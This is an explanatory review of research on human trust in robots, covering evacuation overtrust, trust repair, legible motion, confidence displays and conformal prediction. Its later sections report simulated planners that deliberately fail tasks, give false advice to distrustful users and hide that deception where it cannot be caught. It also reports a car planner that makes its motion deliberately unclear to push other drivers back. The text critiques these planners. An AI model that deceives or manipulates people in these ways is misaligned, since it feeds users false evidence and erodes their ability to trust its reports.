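A failure can lower people's trust only if they notice it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues used a robot that searched the whole maze except the part with the exit, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

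Robinette and four colleagues then ran an evacuation in a real building and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They expected people to abandon a robot that had guided them badly, as people had in virtual buildings. The 26 participants did not know there would be an emergency. Each followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot took 13 of them there efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route. In the room, with the door closed, participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

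Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participants had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 it had just guided badly.

Thirteen people are too few to show that nearly everyone would still follow a robot after bad guidance. Even if one person in five would refuse, all 13 would follow it in about one experiment in 18. But the result does rule out a loss of trust like the one in the virtual maze.

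The researchers tried three variations on 16 more people. In one, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told participants that it had. In another, the robot was immobile, and in the third, it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. According to R&D World, 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the variations did.

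The dark room is the most alarming of these conditions and also one of the smallest, with six participants. At least four of them did not leave safely the way they had come in, but this count could include people who stood and waited instead of walking into the dark.

### Why did they follow?

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations from the researchers that have little to do with trust. Participants may have known they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the study. Most were also students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

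The survey answers support some of these doubts. Wagner, one of the researchers, said that participants rated the evacuation low for realism. Most of them missed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, so they were not choosing the robot over the sign. However, participants said they trusted the robot, and following it meant going against a strong habit, since people in real fires tend to leave by the door they came in through. The smoke may have made this easier, because it filled the hallway that led back to that door.

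Other explanations accept that the trust was real. Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that danger makes people trust a robot more, partly because following it lets them give it responsibility for the decision. This would explain why people abandoned faulty robots in virtual buildings, where nothing could hurt them, but not in a real building. However, this explanation fits badly with the low realism ratings, unless the alarm and smoke unsettled people who knew at some level that the fire was fake.

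The robot's purpose may matter more than any of this. Lee and See found that people base trust partly on a machine's purpose, and this robot had its purpose written on its side. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room is not necessarily bad at finding fire exits, and participants may have treated these as separate functions. In principle, a person with well-resolved trust should do the same. This worried the researchers, because people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail at something similar.

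It is also unclear how far the main result shows overtrust. The back exit was real, and the robot pointed away from the doorway at the smoky end of the building. Judging whether participants trusted the robot too much would require knowing how often such a robot leads people to safety, but a researcher controlled this one, so it had no success rate of its own. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot was plainly wrong there.

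### Evacuations with other people

All of these participants were alone with the robot, whereas people escaping a real building are usually with others. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019) notes that people in emergencies rarely panic and tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) report in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that in simulations, most people followed a crowd running to a different exit from the one the robot recommended (about 78% in one experiment).

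How a robot guides people also affects whether they follow it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) compares two methods. In shepherding, one robot travels with the evacuees all the way to the exit. In a handoff system, robots stand at the junctions and each one points people towards the next. Significantly more people followed the robots in a virtual building when shepherding was used, perhaps because they never had to walk down a corridor without a robot in sight. The paper also describes a physical evacuation by another research group in which about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. That is far lower than 26 out of 26, and the presence of other people is a likely reason, although the robots and buildings also differed.

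Nayyar and Wagner have since used both methods in a real building. A robot leads each participant to a cubicle to read an article, a smoke alarm goes off without warning, and the participant can follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they came. Nearly 70 people had taken part by 2023, some alone and some in groups. To build realistic simulated evacuees, the researchers record walking speed, distance from the robot and the delay before people move. They don't report how many people followed the robot, so this work cannot yet confirm or overturn the 2016 result. A related paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), uses video of 14 people to predict where an evacuee will move next.

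### Repairing trust after a failure

Most research on how a robot can regain people's trust after a failure compares four responses. The robot can apologise, deny that the failure was its fault, explain what went wrong, or promise to do better.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested several of these in a virtual office, after the robot had led people along a roundabout route. One version said "I promise to be a better guide next time." Another apologised, and others added an explanation, such as "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." Some robots gave people a reason to follow them now, for example that the other exit was blocked.

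Trust depended heavily on when the robot gave its message. In Wagner's figures, trust was about 23% when the robot spoke straight after its mistake and about 70% when it spoke during the emergency, as people were choosing an exit. Participants filled in a survey between these two points, and when the survey was shorter, the figures were 33% and 58%. This would be expected if people gradually forget both the mistake and the message, because a shorter gap leaves an early apology fresher in their minds but also leaves the mistake fresher when the apology comes late. However, the gap did not explain the whole difference.

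A well-timed apology is useful if the robot deserves more trust, but it would raise trust just as well in a robot that is about to fail again. Suppose a user expects a robot to succeed 90% of the time when the true rate is 70%. If a failure lowers the expectation to the correct 70% and an apology then raises it to 80%, the apology has made the user's trust less accurate. An apology or a promise adds nothing to the robot's record of successes. An explanation can be evidence of how the robot will perform, but only if it is true. For example, a failure caused by a bad camera matters less once someone has replaced the camera.

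Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. Kalluri summarises work by Esterwood and Robert, who found that after three failures none of the four repair strategies fully restored people's belief that the robot deserved trust. They also found that apologies work better on people who think robots can feel emotion, and that explanations work better on people who think robots act intentionally.

The strategies' limit at three failures is roughly what good calibration requires. Suppose an owner's trust is 10/12, or 0.83, and the owner gives failures no more weight than successes. Three failures in a row lower that trust to 10/15, or 0.67. Unless somebody has fixed the cause, the owner would be wrong to let the robot persuade them to return to 0.83.

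Much of this research took place on screens, where a mistake has little effect on people. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested trust repair with a four-legged robot in a laboratory. Thirty people did two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the participant was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left, which the participant needed to know for the next step. After a success, the robot showed a glad face and confirmed that it had finished. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust four times in each task.

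Trust rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. If a failure lowered someone's trust from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale, a 44% recovery would bring it back to about 63. Because these figures compare trust before and after the apology, they include any trust that would have returned without it.

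Most of the recovery in the total score came from people's ratings of the robot's communication and how it dealt with them. Their ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. This is fairly reassuring, since an apology is better evidence of courtesy than of competence.

Naderi and colleagues also found that trust changed most in younger participants, though the changes did not last. People in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery, and older participants changed their minds least. The study had only 30 participants across all age groups, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

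## What a robot can do to correct its user's trust

A robot can do more good by giving people accurate information before it acts than by apologising after it has broken a wine glass, because the information lets them know when to let it work and when to step in. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that designers should match people's trust to what the robot can do instead of trying to maximise it. People who expect too much of a robot may come into unexpected contact with it, and those who expect too little get no use from it.

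Makers of home robots have a commercial reason to prefer the first mistake. Pagliarani and colleagues complain that makers promote these robots with expressive faces, soft fabrics and carefully chosen videos, which build trust before a buyer has seen the robot do anything. A friendly face looks the same on a robot that succeeds 95% of the time as on one that succeeds 65%, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Information improves the resolution of trust only if it changes with the robot's reliability.

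### Predictable and legible motion

People near a robot usually see it move, so its motion is a natural source of information. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguished two properties of motion that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects. It is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and confidently.

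Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so a path seems less likely the more it costs, for example in length. By Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to",

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal).

Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's true goal with high probability as early as possible. Motion is predictable when an observer who already knows the goal would consider the whole path likely.

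Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart on a table. A robot's hand starts 40 cm back, level with the gap between them, and reaches for the right-hand cup. An observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal, and considers a path half as likely for every extra centimetre of length. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards the right-hand cup, the observer is only 74% sure of the goal, because the same movement would add just 1.5 cm to a path to the other cup. If the hand instead swings outwards, 6 cm to the right and 8 cm forward, the observer is 92% sure. But the swing makes the whole path 1 cm longer than the direct one, so an observer who knew the goal would consider it half as likely. The swing therefore makes the motion more legible but less predictable. With only one cup on the table, the direct path would be best on both counts.

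Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human moving toward one of two objects. Some of them stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Scores combining speed and correctness averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

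The other participants rated how well the motion matched their expectations. The direct path was rated higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and another thought its large hand would knock over the other object. A robot can't move predictably for everyone by taking the direct path, because people disagree about how a machine would naturally move.

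Exaggeration also has a limit. In a further test with 297 people, legibility improved as the path bent farther from the direct line, then levelled off. Another 90 people, who saw only the first half of the movement, were less confident about the most exaggerated path than about a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

Legible motion also has to reveal something people need to know. In a corridor, everyone can guess that a robot is going to the other end, but they can't tell which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way, using five steering methods in turn. On a 9-point scale, people rated the robot's competence lowest (4.62)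 when it steered to make its destination clear. They rated it highest (5.66 and 5.75) with two methods that signalled a passing side and adjusted it to the person's movement. A robot that signalled a side chosen at random beforehand scored 5.05, the same as one that signalled nothing.

People also walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side, but their answers about whether they could quickly tell where it was heading did not differ significantly between methods. The signals seem to have helped people move without making them feel better informed. In a second study with another 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently improve.

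### Clearer motion and the decision to step in

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, used legible motion, which makes a robot's guess about the user's goal clear from how it moves. Their robot arm is meant for people with motor impairments. The user steers it with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in similar directions, a direct movement doesn't reveal which one the robot has guessed, so users keep steering even when they could let go. The researchers tested legible assistance on 20 people in a simulation and 15 with a real arm. Users understood the robot's guess better than with ordinary assistance, and they steered less.

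The user can also judge the robot's confidence from how strongly it assists. The robot takes a larger share of control only when it is more than 60% sure which object the user wants and the hand is fairly near that object. But a robot may be 95% sure that someone wants the wine glass and still drop it, so a user who lets go of the joystick has learned that the robot has the right goal, but not how well it grips.

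A supervisor who understands the robot's goal may still step in at the wrong times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. Each person watched 64 attempts. If left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of them for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The arm's motion was legible, direct, or initially misleading.

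Low trust in the poor robot did not lead people to supervise it closely. They withheld corrections it needed, and were more likely to give the good robot corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected the reverse. People also reacted to smaller errors by the good robot, at least when its motion was legible or direct. Fatigue may be one reason, since the poor robot needed help 48 times and the good one only 16. The researchers had also told participants, falsely, that the robot was learning from them, so some may have decided that the poor one was not worth teaching.

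Clearer motion may also raise trust for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a shared physical task and raised ratings of trust and comfort. Some of that trust was probably deserved, because the team did better, but people might also trust a clumsy robot more if its movements were clear.

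### Confidence displays, explanations and first sessions

A robot could state its chance of success directly. Take the robot that succeeds 95% of the time in tidy rooms and 65% in cluttered ones, with an owner who needs at least 75% to make it worth using. A display that shows 95% and 65% correctly leads the owner to use the robot only in tidy rooms. One that always shows 80% leads the owner to use it everywhere, and so does one that shows 99% and 90%, even though it distinguishes between the rooms. A confidence display therefore needs testing against the robot's record. About 90% of the attempts for which it shows 90% should succeed.

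Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, cite earlier work in which confidence scores and statements of uncertainty made people's trust more appropriate. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that the way a machine presents its confidence changes how people use the information. An accurate score can still mislead someone who takes 90% to mean that the robot is safe to leave alone.

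An experiment by Verhagen and colleagues shows why a rise in trust is a poor test of an explanation. Eighty people searched for disaster victims in a computer game with a virtual agent that warned them about rain three times. In the second warning, the agent wrongly predicted light rain and advised people to carry on. The rain was heavy, and anyone caught outside lost ten points in a game where the maximum score was 36. The agent then explained its mistake and apologised.

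Trust recovered to its earlier level by the end in teams where the person and the agent worked separately, but not in teams where they could or had to act together, for example by carrying a victim. However, trust followed the agent's trustworthiness most closely in the teams that acted together, so judging success by recovery alone would have favored the wrong teams. Every team received the same explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed.

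*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how likely users with high trust in a delivery robot were to keep that trust after a failure. The probability was 0.83 if the robot gave a short explanation, 0.74 if it gave a long one and 0.88 if it denied responsibility. Denial never restored trust that was already low, whereas a long explanation did so with a probability of 0.10. If these figures held through three failures in a row, about 68% of users who started with high trust would have high trust after three denials, compared with 47% after three long explanations. A company that wanted to maximise trust would therefore choose denial, which leads people to blame something else and ignore evidence they need to judge the robot.

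Information can also change what people think of a robot without changing what they do. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues describe a study in which 33 people did tasks with the humanoid robot Pepper, such as feeding a cat and playing Sudoku. Some were told that the robot was autonomous and others that a person was controlling it remotely. What they were told affected how sincere the robot seemed but did not consistently predict trusting behaviour. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable.

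Owners could also learn a robot's limits in a planned first session. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that people should experience these limits before they use a robot unsupervised. Drivers of partly automated cars now mostly learn what the car can't do by watching it fail on their first few drives. Leaving this to chance works badly when a machine is fairly reliable. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, about 35% of owners would see no failures in its first ten jobs.

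A planned session could deliberately include a cluttered room or a slippery glass. The owner would also need to know how common such cases are, because someone who saw five arranged failures in ten attempts might conclude that the robot fails half the time. The lesson can also go out of date as software updates improve the robot or its parts wear out. Pagliarani and colleagues propose the idea but do not test it. Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which people with low expectations of a robot were less disappointed and judged it more favourably. That is a reason for companies to make modest claims, but it does not show that low expectations help people know when to step in.

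### Planning with trust as a hidden state

A robot can also choose the order of its actions with the user's trust in mind. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that does this for a robot arm clearing a table. On the table are three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. The team earns points as follows:

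| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Success rate above which to let it act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column is the break-even reliability, which is 9/(3 + 9) for the glass and 4/(2 + 4) for the can. A sealed bottle does no harm if it falls, so the user never has a reason to stop the robot from trying.

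The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects are left but not the person's trust, θ, which the model represents as a number from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues therefore call their model the trust-POMDP.

After each attempt, trust changes according to a linear rule:

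new θ = α × old θ + β + random variation.

The values of α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person took over. If, for example, α is 0.9 and β is 0.7 after a success, trust of 3 rises to 3.4, while trust of 6 rises only to 6.1. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.6 after a failure, trust of 3 falls to 2.7 and trust of 6 falls to 4.8. In data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, Chen and colleagues found that the higher a person's trust, the more they lost after a failure and the less they gained after a success. Unlike the Beta model, this rule does not make trust harder to change as the robot's record grows.

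The next part of the model predicts whether the person will intervene. Trust first determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The probability that they let it continue is then

P(let it continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure),

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If someone gives the robot a 90% chance with the glass, the expected reward is 1.8 and they let it continue with a probability of 0.86. At 75% the expected reward is zero and the probability is 0.50. At 50% it is only 0.05.

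The formula is less convincing for bottles. It predicts that someone certain the robot will succeed would still take over 27% of the time, because a reward of 1 is too small to make the choice nearly certain. The model with trust fitted people's decisions only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40, where higher is better), and it had more parameters to help it fit.

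Whether a person intervenes is also evidence about their trust. Suppose that people with high trust let the robot take the glass 80% of the time, people with low trust let it do so 40% of the time, and the planner initially assigns each level of trust a probability of 50%. If the person lets the robot take the glass, the probability of high trust rises to 67%. The planner updates its estimate this way after every object.

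The robot then looks for the actions that earn the most points over the whole task, given how each will change the table and the person's trust. With the same figures, a robot that never drops anything earns an average of 1.2 points from the glass if it tries to pick it up while trust is low, and 2.4 if it builds high trust first. It loses almost no points by waiting, because the bottles need clearing anyway.

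### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a planner that ignores how trust changes. The simpler planner started with the most valuable object, so its order was glass, can, bottles. The trust-POMDP started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos and decided at each step whether to intervene. The intervention rate with the trust-POMDP was 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the glass than with the other planner. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, 10 with each planner. Nobody who worked with the trust-POMDP took over the can, and the intervention rate for the glass was 71% lower, which would mean that two people out of ten intervened instead of seven.

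Teams with the trust-POMDP earned significantly more points in both experiments. The test statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory. The laboratory difference is very large, but it comes from only 20 people.

The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake, and anything that discouraged people from intervening would have improved the score. The experiments show that the planner can reduce undertrust, but not whether it would also keep people from overtrusting a less reliable robot.

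Carrying a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can carry a wine glass. An arm that was excellent with bottles and terrible with glasses would earn the same trust by carrying the first three objects. The strategy works partly because users' trust is not well resolved. If it were, they would give the bottles little weight.

The experiments also don't show how much the trust model contributed. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two planners, perhaps because people who let the robot take the glass early gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed. The planners differed mainly in the order in which the robot took the objects, and a robot with a fixed rule to start with the safest object might have done just as well. Chen and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their planner would have a clearer advantage among people with very different levels of trust,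 because the robot could start with the glass when someone already trusted it.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot take the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8 points on average, so the person should always intervene. The planner had the robot reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to stop it.

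Next they allowed the simulated robot to fail deliberately with any object. The robot now began with the can to test the person's trust. If the person took over, the planner inferred that trust was already low and sent the arm to the glass. If the person let it continue, the planner inferred that trust was too high. The robot then fumbled the bottles on purpose so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass.

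Over 10,000 simulated runs each, a planner that could lower trust averaged −1.36 points and one that always tried to maximise it averaged −1.65. This supports the argument for calibrating trust, but the gap is small, at about 0.06 standard deviations, and is statistically significant only because there were so many runs. No one has tested the planner's deliberate failures with human participants.

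The result also depends on the value of a bottle, which Chen and colleagues reduced from 1 point to 0.3 for this simulation. At 0.3, the robot loses 0.9 points by dropping all three bottles on purpose. Each rescue of the glass saves 7.8 points, so dropping the bottles is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original value, the robot would lose 3 points, and a rescue would have to become at least 38 percentage points more likely.

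The model also gives the robot no better option. The robot has to keep reaching for objects until the table is clear, so it can't leave the glass for the person, and it can't warn them because the arm can't speak. A robot with a red light that meant "I often drop these" could avoid the loss without dropping any bottles.

### Is it deception?

A deliberate failure gives the person false evidence. It lowers their trust only if they believe the robot tried to pick up the bottle and couldn't. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, and the plan depends on that assumption.

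The plan can be defended because it serves a goal the person shares and gives them a more accurate view of how well the robot handles the glass. They lose a few easy points and avoid a large penalty, a trade-off many people would accept if somebody explained it to them. But they are also left with a false view of how well the robot handles the bottles, and may carry them by hand for months afterwards. The model leaves out this harm because it represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

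One test of a method is whether it would still work if the person knew about it. A planned first session passes, since an owner can learn from a demonstration of failure even if they know it was arranged. Starting with the bottles mostly passes too, because the successes are real, though an owner who knew the reason for the order might give them less weight. Secret fumbling fails, and it seems hard to justify in a robot that has a light, a screen or a voice, since honest warnings can do the same job.

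People who discover that a robot has been deceiving them may also stop trusting it altogether, as Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) expect in *ToP-ToM*. That would be a serious loss for a gain of a few points on one evening's table, but their evidence is a simulation, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Later planners

A planner can start to manipulate people even if deliberate failure isn't one of its options. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. One version of the simulation assumes that people with low trust ignore the robot and use their own judgement, and the other assumes that they do the opposite of what it recommends.

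Under the second assumption, that people who distrust the planner do the opposite of what it advises, the planner learned to give those people bad advice. They did the right thing by going against it, and the bad advice kept their trust low enough for this to work again. The planner did not learn to do this under the first assumption, that distrustful people ignore advice, because bad advice can't steer someone who ignores it. Whether the robot gave honest advice therefore depended on the designer's assumption about human behaviour.

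Guo and colleagues then added a reward for gaining trust, largest at the early sites. When trust started at 0.67, the average score barely changed, going from −798 to −801, and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63. When trust started at 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833 and final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Honest advice therefore lowered the score substantially only where the planner had been manipulating people. Those figures assume that people do the opposite of what they are told. If people used their own judgement instead, the manipulative planner scored −809, while one that correctly assumed this scored −711. At the last site, the planner with the added reward could still manipulate people, because it had little future trust left to protect.

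Rewarding trust can also lead a planner to deceive people when they won't notice. Yu and colleagues simulated a card game in which an opponent may lie about the cards they put down. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its human partner whether to challenge. A planner that maximized only the team's score gave a distrustful partner the opposite of the right advice. The partner made the best choice 73% of the time.

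Yu and colleagues' alternative planner also took trust into account. When the opponent was cheating, a challenge would turn over the cards and expose the bad advice, and in these cases the planner cut its use of reverse psychology from 3,484 occasions to 192. When the opponent was honest and the cards stayed face down, the planner increased its use from 454 occasions to 1,468. This protects trust by hiding the deception, and the distrustful partner's accuracy fell to 42%, below the 53% they achieved with random advice. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and performance, but a designer who wants honest advice has to penalise false advice directly, whether or not anyone can catch it.

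*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can trade other drivers' trust for influence over them. People who meet a polite automated car every day may learn that it always gives way, and stop letting it merge. The planner can respond with the opposite of legible motion, making drivers unsure whether the car will yield, which tends to make them more cautious. The planner treats collision avoidance as a strict limit and weighs influence against trust within it.

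Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 20 merges against each of three versions of a robot car. Their median trust on a 7-point scale was 5 for a version that was always transparent, 2 for one that always acted to influence drivers, and 3 for one that switched between the two. The switching version held drivers back about as well as the one that always acted to influence them. People found the switching version harder to anticipate than the transparent one, with median ratings of 4 and 6 respectively.

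Chen and colleagues' robot at least lowers trust for the benefit of the person it works with. Mun and colleagues' car benefits itself and its passengers, while the other driver gives up space and comfort without having agreed to it. Mun and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the car to behave safely but did not compare the answers with how safe each version was. The lower ratings could reflect undertrust or a fair judgement of a car that sometimes makes its behaviour hard to interpret.

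## Robots that ask for help when they are unsure

A robot that works alone most of the time has to detect when it needs help. The delivery robot in Tallinn failed to do this before it drove onto the crossing. To ask at the right moment, a robot has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and an AI model's own confidence is often a poor estimate.

### Why a model's own confidence is a poor trigger

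Many robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an instruction into steps. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a robot asks a person for help whenever the product of all the token probabilities in a plan is low, it will tend to ask more often about longer plans, because each added token shrinks the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token plan scores 0.59 and a ten-token plan scores 0.35, even though the model is equally sure of every token in both. The model may also split its probability between two wordings of the same plan, which makes it look unsure of the plan when it isn't.

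A robot could instead ask the model to state how confident it is. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested this on software agents that carry out long tasks. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. One likely reason, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, is that the same internal parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, so a bias in one carries over to the other. In their example, a robot picks up disinfectant when someone asks for hairspray. A model that confuses the two bottles will probably also be confident in its choice.

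A confidence signal can also work in one model and fail in another. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) tested token probability as a confidence signal on two models that control robot arms. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run looked less certain than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was 83% for one model, based on only 26 failures in 600 runs, and 49% for the other. Like a confidence display, such a signal needs to be checked against the robot's record.

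### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a short list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do next.

KnowNo first turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model proposes four different next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, so every answer is one token long and the length of a plan no longer affects its score.

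Next, researchers collect calibration cases, which are situations like those the robot will meet, and mark the right answer in each. For every case they calculate how badly the right answer fits the model's confidence:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer.

They sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an error target ε, the threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.

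In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, or none, it asks a person.

The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, provided the case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the right option stays on the list. This holds however poor the model's confidence estimates are.

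Ren and colleagues used the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer please" in an office kitchen with more than one drawer. The model's options included putting the Coke in the top or bottom drawer, just picking it up, and picking up a Pepsi. Suppose q is 0.70, so the robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.46 to the top drawer, 0.38 to the bottom drawer and less than 0.10 to everything else, two options remain and the robot asks which drawer the person means. If the person had said "top drawer", the model might have given that option 0.90, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

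A stricter error target makes the robot ask more questions. At a 5% target, q becomes the 95th smallest score, so the required probability falls and more options stay on the list. A very strict target also needs many calibration cases, because n + 1 must be at least 1/ε. To aim for one error in 4,000, roughly the record of the robots at the Tallinn junction, researchers would need at least 3,999 cases. With only 3,999, the highest score would set the threshold, and the robot might ask about nearly everything.

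The risk of error grows with the number of steps in a task. If a robot has a 90% chance of being right at each of five steps, and its errors are independent, it gets through all five only 59% of the time. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that well-calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence over the whole task. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each calibration task one score, based on the step where the model gave the right answer its lowest probability. A single threshold then covers the whole task.

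### How KnowNo performed

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They used language models from 2023, which are now well out of date, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the method behaves.

| Test | Target | Chose the right plan | Finished the task | Asked for help | Finished without any help |
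|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

KnowNo came close to its target for choosing plans, but it asked for help on most tasks. A simpler rule, which adds options from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a set level, needed even more help to choose equally good plans. With this simpler rule, the robot asked for help on 81% of the kitchen tasks and in every food trial.

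KnowNo asked for help more often when people's instructions were vaguer. In a simulation with blocks and bowls, it asked 18% of the time when people used an unusual word such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 79% when they requested "a few" blocks. Applying conformal prediction to the probability of whole sentences raised these figures to 32% and 100%. The method can therefore hold the error rate down even with a bad confidence score, but the robot has to ask more questions.

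A weaker model also makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo also chose the right plan for 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it would have asked for help on 86% of them. Even a robot with a very poor model could meet any target success rate by asking for help on every task.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If researchers calibrate a robot in a tidy kitchen but its owner's kitchen is cluttered, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Homes also change, so a threshold that worked in January may be wrong by June.

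Even when the cases match, 90% is only an average, like the overall rate of the robot that handled cups better than glasses. If nine in ten instructions are routine, a robot that gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the unusual ones still meets the 90% target.

The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration cases, so the true rate for any one set can be lower. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, about one calibration set in a hundred would leave the robot with a true rate below 82%. Ren and colleagues therefore collected 400 cases and used a stricter threshold, so that they could be 99% sure of reaching the target.

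The human helper also has to be right. If the robot asks for help on 67% of its tasks and the helper is wrong one time in ten, its success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. A robotaxi has already received a wrong answer after asking a remote helper for information.

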